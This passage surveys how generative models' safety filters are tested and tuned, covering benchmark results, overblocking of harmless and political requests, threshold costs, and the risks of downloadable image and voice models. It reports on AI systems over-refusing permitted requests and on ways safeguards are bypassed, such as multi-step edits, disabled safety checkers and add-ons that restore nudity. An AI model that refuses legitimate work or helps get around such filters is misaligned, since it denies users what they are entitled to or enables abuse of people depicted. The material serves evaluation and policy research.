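Many of the test prompts should be harmless, since a filter that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test with only harmful requests. The harmless prompts should also look suspicious, because almost any filter will allow a picture of a kitten. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, built such a set for image generators, with 4,600 harmless prompts and 1,785 harmful ones. One harmless prompt asks for a video-game scene in which the player plans heroin-smuggling routes. The matching harmful prompt asks for smugglers in a warehouse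 charting their routes on a large map. A language model wrote the prompts, and people checked a sample. In every category, more than 92% of the prompts that the model had labeled harmless really were, so a few of the refusals counted as wrong in this test were probably right.

Human reviewers disagree too, and a simple percentage can hide it. Suppose two reviewers each mark 50 of 1,000 images as prohibited, but have only 10 of those images in common. They agree on 920 images, or 92%, yet they would have agreed on about 90.5% if each had picked 50 at random. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

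kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance-corrected agreement here is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A result that low often means the written rule is unclear, and the provider should fix the rule before blaming the filter.

A good score is stronger evidence when the test is larger. If a system passes 300 hostile prompts without a failure, the provider can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of such prompts. If it passes only 30 without a failure, the true rate could still be almost 10% at the same confidence level.

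Real users also think of requests that testers didn't, so measurement has to continue after release. Wrong flags are easy to count, because reviewers can look at a sample of flagged items. Misses are much harder to find. In the earlier example of a filter that missed 5 prohibited images in a million, reviewers who picked unflagged images at random would have to check about 200,000 for each miss they found. They can find misses more efficiently by sampling heavily from images that scored just below the threshold and by following up complaints. A small random sample is still useful, because some prohibited images, such as a forged receipt, may score close to zero.

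### One model, text and pictures

*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared text and image output more thoroughly than earlier benchmarks had. It tested two commercial systems, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which newer models have since replaced, and 13 open ones: Qwen-Image, Qwen2.5-VL, Nexus-GEN, BAGEL, Show-o, Show-o2, BLIP3-o, OmniGen2, SEED-X, Janus-Pro, UniLiP, UniPic 2.0 and UniWorld-V1.

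The researchers started from descriptions of 781 harmful pictures and 1,226 harmful texts. They prepared four ways of asking for each picture and three for each text, for a total of 6,802 test cases. Six categories apply to both pictures and text: violence, sexual content, hate, illicit and dangerous content, forgery and manipulation, and disturbing content. Pictures have one additional category, legal rights, which includes copyright and likeness. Text has three: cybersecurity, privacy, and scams.

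Three AI models judged the results, and their severity scores correlated closely with those of human raters on a sample (0.96). The table shows how often the five systems that could do all seven tasks gave an unsafe result.

| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 | Nexus-GEN | OmniGen2 | UniWorld-V1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture from a written prompt | 26.4% | 44.0% | 42.6% | 55.8% | 59.6% |
| Edit of one picture | 29.0% | 51.6% | 40.2% | 44.9% | 45.5% |
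| Two pictures combined | 34.8% | 43.5% | 28.2% | 26.1% | 28.5% |
| Picture edited over several turns | 31.3% | 53.9% | 19.4% | 17.4% | 36.0% |
| Text from a written prompt | 6.2% | 36.4% | 43.1% | 44.3% | 49.8% |
| Text from a picture | 5.5% | 26.5% | 42.5% | 32.8% | 47.2% |
| Text from a picture and a prompt | 12.7% | 36.0% | 41.9% | 34.6% | 43.3% |

GPT-5 had the largest gap, with unsafe results in about 30% of the picture tasks and 8% of the text tasks on average. For both commercial systems, multi-step editing was also riskier than a direct request, probably because each step can look harmless by itself. A provider that tests only written prompts would miss these risks.

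Lee and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that image output is consistently more vulnerable than text output. Given a direct written request, 11 of the 12 models that produce both produced unsafe images more often than unsafe text. Averaged over all the tasks, though, the three open models in the table were unsafe slightly more often in text, probably because they were bad at combining images and following a series of edits.

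In an extreme case, the older Show-o model gave no unsafe answers when the harmful instruction was inside a picture. But its severity score was 1.00, the score for a harmless answer, while a refusal scores 0. So it apparently answered every time, perhaps without being able to read the instruction. Its successor, Show-o2, was unsafe 13.2% of the time. A low failure rate can mean that the model is weak, and a provider should expect the rate to rise when the model improves.

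The picture and text requests also came from different lists, so some of the gap may be due to their subjects. "Gemini 2.5" was two models, one for pictures and a larger one for text. Neither difference seems likely to explain a gap as large as GPT-5's. The test contains only requests for prohibited content, so it can't measure how much overblocking accompanies GPT-5's low rates in text.

### Pictures that look harmless

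Many image tests check for blood, nudity or hate symbols. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead checks for pictures that do harm because of how someone can use them, such as a cheerful cartoon poster that gives unsafe advice about medicine.

Their 669 prompts ask for pictures that would help someone carry out a harmful act, serve as false evidence, imitate an app or website, borrow an institution's authority, or make harmful content persuasive. The prompts cover ten domains:

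- physical hazards and violence
- chemical and biological risks
- self-harm and substance misuse
- misleading medical advice
- financial fraud
- forged identities and credentials
- cyber and platform abuse
- disinformation
- hate, extremism and harassment
- sexual content and exploitation

The 11 image generators refused an average of 2.45% of the requests. GPT Image 2 refused the most, at 5.38%, but when it complied, its pictures achieved the harmful aim most fully. AI judges rated this on a scale from 1 to 5, and about 95% of GPT Image 2's pictures scored above 4. In general, the generators that followed prompts most faithfully also produced the most harmful results.

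OpenAI's own test of a newer image model found unsafe pictures for only about 1% of hostile prompts. Much of the difference probably comes from what each test counts as unsafe. The ratings in *FVH-Bench* measure how useful a picture appears to be, and nobody checked whether a fake record would fool a bank.

The researchers then ran existing filters on 500 of the harmful pictures and 200 harmless ones of the same types, such as ordinary posters and records.

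| Filter | Harmful pictures caught | Harmless pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard v1.2 | 1.6% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 4, picture only | 14.6% | 0% |
| ImageGuard | 20.4% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard 4, picture and prompt | 43.0% | 0% |
| Shieldstral | 44.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 with a general safety policy | 62.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 with the researchers' checklist | 90.8% | 0% |

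ShieldGemma 2 flagged harmful and harmless pictures at almost the same rate, so its flags didn't help tell them apart in this test. Llama Guard 4 caught almost three times as many harmful pictures when it was also given the prompt, which supports checking the prompt and picture together.

For each harmful use, the checklist covers whether the picture has the relevant content, whether that content would do real harm, and whether the design supports the harm. It also allows for context that makes the picture harmless. This is a sensible policy for a reasoning filter, but the same researchers defined the harmful uses and wrote the checklist, so 90.8% may be optimistic for other pictures. The zero false alarm rates are also uncertain. With no mistakes on 200 harmless pictures, the real rate could still be 1.5%, or 15,000 wrong flags per million harmless pictures.

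### Tests of generated sound

There is less evidence for audio. In *TTA-Bench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested ten models that turn written descriptions into audio, using 300 hostile prompts covering hate, violence and self-harm, sexual content, shocking content, and illegal activity. They had no ready-made detector for harmful sounds, so they paid two listeners to label each clip and added more when the first two disagreed.

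The listeners judged 70% of AudioLDM's clips to be toxic, the lowest rate of any model, and 95% of Tango 2's, the highest. These are mostly research models from 2023 and 2024 with few safeguards, so the figures don't measure how often commercial voice products fail. AudioLDM may have had the lowest rate because it can barely produce speech. In a separate test of clips about people, about three-quarters of its output contained no recognizably male or female voice.

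*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) tested audio filters on more than 10,000 clips in 17 languages. The clips include children's voices, cloned celebrity voices, gunshots and screams, as well as harmless ones such as news reports and sirens from films. For speech, a filter had to judge both the voice and the words correctly, because a sentence that is fine from an adult may be unacceptable in a child's voice.

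| Filter | Risky voices with risky words | Sounds without speech | Clips from attacks on voice generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Audio | 28.9% correct | 72.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 35.7% correct | 74.9% | 73.2% |
| AudioGuard | 83.2% correct | 87.6% | 89.0% |

The general models mostly failed to recognize the voice. They were reasonably good at understanding what people said, and Gemini 3 got 90% right on an outside test that concentrates on the words. The comparison favors AudioGuard, since its designers made the test and trained their filter for these categories. Of the harmful clips, they also kept only those that ordinary transcript filters had missed. A single accuracy figure combines misses with false alarms, so a provider can't use it to choose a threshold.

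No public benchmark seems to send the same hostile requests to the leading commercial voice generators and count how many they fulfil. Such a test would be hard to build. For impersonation, for example, listeners would have to judge whether each cloned voice is convincing. *VIPBench* (2026) collects such judgments, but only for 100 public figures speaking American English, and nearly all its clones come from one commercial system. Testing clones of private people would require their consent, and each new language or accent would require new recordings and new listeners.

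Testing how voice assistants respond to harmful questions is easier. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) gives a model the same harmful prompt in writing and in speech. It first checks that the model understood the recording, because a harmless answer to a misheard question would otherwise count as safe. But converting written prompts to speech tests only how the model responds to the words, not to who is speaking. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) found that models can detect that a child is speaking and still not adjust their answers.

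### How much harmless content gets blocked

*OVERT* tested image generators that are now old, but its results are still useful as history. The web version of DALL-E 3 refused 51.7% of the harmless prompts, and the version developers used directly refused 18.5%. Stable Diffusion 3.5 refused only 2% of the harmless prompts, but it handled just 19.5% of the harmful ones safely.

Cheng and colleagues describe a fundamental trade-off between safety and overblocking, and the two were very strongly correlated across models and categories (0.898). But some filters did better than others on both. The developers' version of DALL-E 3 refused fewer harmless prompts than Google's Imagen 3 (18.5% against 29.1%) and handled more harmful ones safely (67.4% against 57.5%). Some refusals were also backwards, as in one test where a model refused to draw the video-game smugglers but drew the realistic ones.

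Rewriting the prompt before generation, a common remedy, reduced refusals, but often by changing what the user had asked for. Only 44% of the rewritten prompts about illegal activities kept their original meaning.

A benchmark can't show what a refusal is like for the user. In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) analyzed 130 Reddit posts about six AI products, along with the comments. Users complained that five of the products blocked harmless requests and that all six ignored context. One user couldn't ask DALL-E for a "headshot." Another was refused a marriage between Batman and Catwoman but allowed one between Nightwing and Starfire.

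Getting a mistake corrected was often difficult. Only 5 of 14 products had policies that clearly explained how to appeal without taking legal action, and most of those appeals were for account restrictions rather than blocked content. One user whose account OpenAI had closed said it took five months to get it back. Another became so afraid of warnings that they stopped using the tool, an effect that counting refusals would miss. The users' posts date from October 2024 or earlier, and the researchers found them by searching for words such as "censor" and "ban," so the sample can't be used to estimate how common these problems were.

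The evidence of change over time is better for chatbots. In early 2024 the Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, found that most chatbots refused more than 40% of its prompts on controversial subjects, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*. The think tank's *That Violates My Policies* (2025) reports that some models had become more open by April 2025. In its latest comparison, the think tank found that outright refusals had become rare. It also found modest evidence of a milder practice, in which the model adds arguments against the view the user asked it to express. A provider that counts only refusals would miss this practice.

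Refusals can be rare overall but common for particular subjects. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* tested AI models with requests for flyers and poems criticizing governments and leaders. The models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of requests about countries that restrict it. According to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*, the Board, which Meta funds, tested ten models from six companies and sent its requests from Australia, where the restrictive laws don't apply. PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reported that Claude would write a pamphlet against President Trump or King Charles but not against the king of Thailand.

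### Unequal mistakes

An average error rate can also hide differences between groups of people. In the clearest case so far, OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse material missed far more images of Black children than of other children.

There is less evidence about wrong refusals. One known case is GPT-4o's voice check, which ended too many conversations in languages other than English. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests whether audio models refuse harmless questions that seem harmful. Questions of that kind could also be used to test whether models wrongly refuse some groups of speakers more often than others.

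Few published measurements show how wrong blocks vary by skin tone or accent. A provider can make its own by changing one thing at a time, for example by having speakers with different accents read the same harmless script, or by requesting the same beach photo with people of different skin tones. The sample needs to be fairly large, because with 100 recordings per group, a gap of 8 percentage points in the block rate could easily be chance.

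### Free expression and the people in the pictures

The free-expression objection to strict filters builds on Joanne Jang's point that companies never see what their refusals prevent, such as a protest flyer. The Oversight Board's results raise the more specific worry that models may carry one government's censorship into countries that never adopted it. In *An Export We Don't Want*, the Board asks companies to disclose when legal restrictions or government pressure have probably influenced an output, and calls for continuous assessment by independent experts.

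Child-safety groups and victims of intimate fakes would reply that these studies count only users' losses. Users who get refusals can complain on Reddit, but a woman in a fake nude may never have used the product, so no measure of user satisfaction includes her. Her loss is also much harder to reverse, because nobody can recall a picture that has spread through a school, whereas a user can rephrase a refused request in a minute. One user in the Reddit study made a similar point, saying they were glad that such tools hadn't existed in their teens and that OpenAI was now protecting people from deepfakes.

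Both sides are right, but mostly about different cases. The free-expression objection is strongest for political text, where a miss usually does little damage and a refusal can silence a critic. The victims' reply is strongest for realistic sexual images, where few people have a good reason to make what the filter blocks. The two arguments conflict over realistic political satire and nudity in art or medicine. A provider has to settle those cases by comparing the harm from misses and wrongful blocks in each category, because a general preference for openness or safety can't settle them.

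### Pricing the two kinds of mistake

The comparison can be put as a sum:

total cost = (misses × cost of a miss) + (wrong blocks × cost of a wrong block)

The table below uses the same invented filter as before, on a million images of which 100 are prohibited. At its four thresholds, from lowest to highest, the filter misses 1, 5, 20 and 40 prohibited images and wrongly blocks about 20,000, 5,000, 500 and 50 allowed ones. A wrong block counts as one unit of harm, roughly a user's brief annoyance. The harm values for a miss are also invented. The lowest total in each row is in bold.

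| Category | Cost of a miss | Low threshold | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild gore | 10 | 20,010 | 5,050 | 700 | **450** |
| Hateful caricature | 100 | 20,100 | 5,500 | **2,500** | 4,050 |
| Sexual fake of a real adult | 500 | 20,500 | **7,500** | 10,500 | 20,050 |
| Sexual image of a child | 10,000 | **30,000** | 55,000 | 200,500 | 400,050 |

Each category needs a different threshold, even though the filter is equally accurate for all four. If the provider used the medium threshold for every category, it would block about 5,000 harmless pictures to stop some mild gore, and it would miss four more sexual images of children than necessary.

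Choosing a threshold means weighing missed images against wrong blocks, though people may dislike making that comparison. Moving from low to medium spares about 15,000 users a wrong block and lets four more prohibited images through. A provider that makes this change is implicitly treating one miss as less serious than about 3,750 wrong blocks.

The harm from a wrong block also varies. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with thoughts of self-harm and gets a bare refusal suffers more than brief annoyance. If a miss counts as 500 units of harm and a wrong block as 20, the best threshold in the table moves from medium to high. A provider can also reduce the harm from wrong blocks by offering a useful alternative or a quick appeal, and can then justify a stricter filter.

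Some rules need two thresholds. Kang and colleagues let a rule combine scores for the voice and the words, so a filter can be set to block a clip only when it probably contains both a child's voice and sexual content. Neither score alone would justify a block, because children's voices are harmless in a cartoon and sexual words may be acceptable from an adult.

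## Setting rules for models that users can download

A provider can apply strict filters to sexual fakes and looser ones to mild gore only while it runs the filters itself. Once it releases a model's weights (the numbers produced by training), people can run the model on their own computers. The provider then can't see their requests or the results, and it has no accounts to suspend.

A developer can include a filter in the download, but users can delete it. One example is the Safety Checker, an optional program that checks pictures from Stable Diffusion and similar models for explicit content. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) collected 23,947 image models and add-ons that their makers advertised for uses that hosting sites prohibit or restrict, mostly sexual content and copyrighted characters. Only 45 of the 1,141 complete models included the Safety Checker, and eight of those came with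 instructions for disabling it.

After release, the provider has to rely on what it left out of the training data, how it trained the model to behave, the licence, and the rules of the sites where people share models.

Licence terms mainly restrain companies. In July 2025 Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, prohibited sexually explicit uses of its models. Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, announced in *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that it would withdraw Stability's core models from its online generator. People running downloaded copies on their own computers had much less reason to comply.

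### How an add-on changes a model

Trained behavior survives a download, but users can train the model further. The usual method for image models is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers. LoRA leaves each table W alone and adds a correction, which it gets by multiplying two much thinner tables, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. Training them therefore takes little compute, and other people can load the resulting small file onto the same model.

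*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that people could make an add-on that lets a model depict a particular person with as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a good home computer. Removing a person's photos from the model's original training data would therefore give that person very little protection.

### What to remove before release

Users can easily add a real person's face to an image model, so developers who want to prevent sexual fakes usually try to keep nudity out of the model. Stability AI did this for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in 2022, but its filter was so strict that it also removed many ordinary pictures of people from the training data. Users complained that the model drew people badly, and the company loosened the filter two weeks later. Users can also restore nudity with add-ons. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic,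 2025) lists one called "Nudify XL" that had been downloaded more than 360,000 times.

Many open-weight speech models can copy a voice from a few seconds of audio without further training, because the download includes the encoder that turns a recording into a voice profile. A developer can leave out the encoder and supply a fixed set of voices without making those voices sound worse. ByteDance released MegaTTS 3 without its encoder in 2025, but within months an outside developer had published a substitute. Leaving out the encoder also prevents people who have lost their speech from recreating their own voices.

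With text, the main concern is dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more transmissible. Removing this material from the training data works better than removing images, because the subject is narrow and users can't restore it with as few as 20 examples, as they can with photos. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered hazardous biology out of the data they used to train language models. The models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of such material, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt. They were also small, and a larger model might work out more of the missing material from ordinary biology.

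A developer should test the model as an attacker would use it. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI retrained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and found that the copy stayed below the company's High threshold. An image developer could run a similar test by using photos of a consenting colleague to train an add-on.

### Five image models without their filters

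*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, October 2026) tested five open-weight models with external filters switched off. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (SD3.5) and FLUX.1-dev are standard releases. AbsoluteReality and Juggernaut-XL are versions that community developers retrained and marketed as able to make sexual content.

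In one study, researchers took captions from news photographs and had a language model rewrite them as requests for explicit sex, gore, harmful stereotypes, self-harm or hate. For example, a caption about a politician waiting backstage became a scene with a glowing swastika behind him. Of the five language models they tried, Phi-4 apparently refused most of the time, but Mistral-Nemo complied and runs on a single consumer graphics card. Anyone who gets a refusal can download a different model, so one careful developer can't prevent this kind of misuse.

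Eight people rated 1,500 images, including 250 made from the original captions for comparison. The table shows how often each model produced the kind of harm requested.

| Request | SDXL | SD3.5 | FLUX.1-dev | AbsoluteReality | Juggernaut-XL | All five | All five, excluding mild cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit sex | 32% | 36% | 66% | 54% | 50% | 48% | 38% |
| Gore | 74% | 98% | 94% | 84% | 96% | 89% | 85% |
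| Stereotypes | 34% | 66% | 36% | 46% | 40% | 44% | 32% |
| Self-harm | 22% | 58% | 60% | 4% | 28% | 34% | 23% |
| Hate | 28% | 70% | 62% | 32% | 36% | 46% | 28% |

Each model's figure is based on about 50 images, too few to establish whether SD3.5 (70%) or FLUX.1-dev (62%) is worse for hate. Both were clearly worse than SDXL. Excluding the cases that raters considered mild has its largest effect in this category, lowering the overall rate from 46% to 28%.

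AbsoluteReality rarely depicted self-harm but readily produced gore, so it may simply have been bad at following the more complicated prompts.

The retrained models weren't consistently worse than the standard ones. Human raters identified more sexual images from FLUX.1-dev than from any other model. An automated filter, run on a larger set, flagged 46% of AbsoluteReality's answers to sexual prompts and only 10% of FLUX.1-dev's. But the filter had missed about 70% of the sexual images that people identified, so the human ratings are better evidence.

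The raters judged 31% of FLUX.1-dev's harmful images clearly realistic, compared with less than 2% of SD3.5's. FLUX.1-dev is probably more useful for disinformation, because a fake news photograph, unlike a hateful poster, needs to look real.

When a model has no built-in filter, the sites where people post its pictures have to catch the harmful ones. Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested three filters on the rated images. The table gives each filter's recall, with precision in parentheses.

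| Harm | OpenAI | Amazon Rekognition | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 30% (98%) | 71% (65%) | 20% (10%) |
| Violence | 69% (93%) | 63% (94%) | 37% (59%) |
| Self-harm | 15% (93%) | 65% (18%) | 59% (9%) |
| Hate | 4% (4%) | 7% (100%) | 56% (22%) |
| Stereotypes | 8% (5%) | 0% (0%) | 32% (10%) |

OpenAI's result on hate is unsurprising, because its moderation service doesn't check images for hate. Its recall on self-harm is low, but a site could catch many more of these images by setting the threshold below the 0.5 used in the test, because the filter scores an image that shows self-harm higher than one that doesn't about 95% of the time. A different threshold wouldn't help with stereotypes, because all three filters ranked those images no better than chance.

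### Models made to depict one person

Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" that were uploaded to Civitai between November 2022 and the end of 2024. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times. Wagner and Cetinic used the site's flag for real people instead of the tag and counted 33,804.

Hawkins and colleagues labeled 2,083 of the models by hand and found that 96% depicted women. Wagner and Cetinic identified 8,243 of the people depicted. Actors were the largest group among both women and men, and adult performers came second among women. Many of the people were associated with the United States, Britain or Japan.

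Those results leave out most private people, because Wagner and Cetinic used language models to identify the subjects. Hawkins and colleagues found more than 1,000 "Celebrity" models with an Instagram tag, including one of a person with fewer than 10,000 followers.

About 15% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy," and only 0.2% had the tag "nude." These figures probably understate how many were meant for sexual images, since Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave makers a reason to avoid those tags. At the time, the site's rules applied mainly to the images displayed on it. A model of an actress could stay up if its sample images showed her fully clothed, regardless of what people generated with it on their own computers.

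### Payment companies and Civitai's ban

Civitai tightened its rules in 2025 under pressure from payment companies. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported in April that the site was also ending payments for content showing real people and making such content harder to find. The loss of income probably discouraged few creators, because the "Celebrity" models had earned a total of only about $1,500 in tips.

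On May 22 Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person, even those suitable for children. Its *Policy Update* (2025) said this was required to continue talks with specialist payment companies. Civitai also cited new laws in the US and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. LA Weekly reported that the site's card processor stopped serving it the day after the announcement because the processor was uncomfortable with explicit AI content. In July a similar site, Tensor.Art, restricted pornographic and celebrity models under similar pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

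The payment companies quickly got the site to adopt a ban, which its critics had not managed to do. But these companies are poorly placed to write content rules because their main concern is their own risk, and the ban also removed harmless portraits.

Civitai couldn't recall files that people had already downloaded. Users uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, a much larger site for sharing AI models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hugging Face's rules already prohibited sexual content made without the consent of the person shown. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the company removed some, but not all, of the models Transformer had flagged.

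CivArchive, a site with no published content policy, links to copies of models stored elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found 997 models there that Civitai had removed. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the forum 4chan, examined sexual models that users shared through one such archive. The original sites had deleted 63% of them at least once, but people could still download them. The study recommends that sites focus on stopping harmful models before publication. Sites can do this more easily for a model named after an actress than for one called "blonde_v3" that someone trained on photos of a neighbor.

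There is little evidence of how far the ban reduced the total. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found a brief rise in the sharing of such tools on 4chan, but it came two months after the ban, so the connection is uncertain. Wang and colleagues found only 935 models of real people across eight sites in data up to May 2026, but they searched with about ten keywords per category and could easily have missed a model labeled only with someone's name. All seven sites with published policies prohibited or restricted such models.

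### Models that run on the host's computers

Many people use open-weight models without downloading them. Hugging Face hosts "Spaces," which are web pages that run a model for visitors. It can check requests and outputs there much as a closed provider can.

In *Unmoderated by Design*, a study for the nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined popular Spaces. Only 3% had code to check their output, and none had code to check prompts or uploaded images. The researchers also asked nine leading image-editing models to make the person in an AI-generated picture topless, and seven did.

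They then set up their own editing pages, which recorded requests but returned only an error message. Of the 1,081 requests they received in a week, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualize the person in the picture. About 6.7% of the sexual requests targeted a minor. These pages may have attracted people whom commercial services had turned away, so the percentages don't describe image editing in general. Only 3.6% of the requests involved recognizable people, which suggests a list of protected celebrities would have prevented very little of the abuse.

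The US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published a letter in July asking Hugging Face how it reviewed such tools before making them public. A host that runs a model should have to meet the same standard as any other provider, since it can install filters too.

### How the EU ban treats open releases

The EU AI Act's ban on systems that make intimate fakes or child sexual abuse material applies to open-source systems, many of which are exempt from the Act's other rules. A provider's safeguards must be reasonable for the specific system. When people get around those safeguards, Recital 12 of the EU's 2026 regulation calls for reasonable corrective action that takes account of the release strategy, "such as open-source releases."

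A company that runs a website can often block a new way around its safeguards within hours. The developer of a downloadable model can publish a corrected version and ask hosts to remove an add-on, but it can't change the copies people already have. The recital seems to allow for this difference, but it mentions open-source releases only in connection with corrections, so a developer shouldn't assume that weaker prevention is acceptable at the start. Arguably, prevention should be stronger when correction is so difficult.

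The ban covers results that people can reproduce without "significant technical modification," and courts haven't yet decided what that means for open models. Deleting the line of code that runs a filter hardly seems significant. Training an add-on might count as significant, but loading one that someone else has trained takes a few clicks.

The AI Act also distinguishes a model from a system, which has other parts such as a user interface. The weights alone may therefore fall outside the ban until someone builds them into a system, such as a web page that digitally undresses people in uploaded photos.

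### Deciding what to release

Open release lets outsiders do research that a provider might not allow, such as testing a model with its filters off. It also protects privacy, for example by letting a therapist summarize notes without sending them to a company. Someone who has lost their speech can keep using a voice clone after the company that made the software closes. People can also make lawful material that commercial products block, such as erotic fiction or a pamphlet criticizing a king.

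The main argument against releasing a model for download is that nobody can reverse the release. When people run models privately on their laptops, it is also harder for a woman whose face is in an add-on to discover the abuse. According to Transformer, Hugging Face executives wrote of deepfake pornography that "responsibility lies with society as a whole." But the developer decides what goes into a model, and the host decides which models stay on its site, so both have more control than society does.

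Supporters of release reply that withholding one model achieves little when similar ones are already available. That is a good reason to release another model that draws faces, but not to release the first open model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

A developer should consider what each capability would add to those already available, and it can often withhold one part of a model and release the rest. It could publish a speech model with fixed voices, or a text model that stays below the danger threshold even after retraining, while keeping a photo editor on its own servers until it reliably refuses to undress people. Researchers could apply for access to the withheld parts, but this would do little for users who want privacy or independence from the company's rules.
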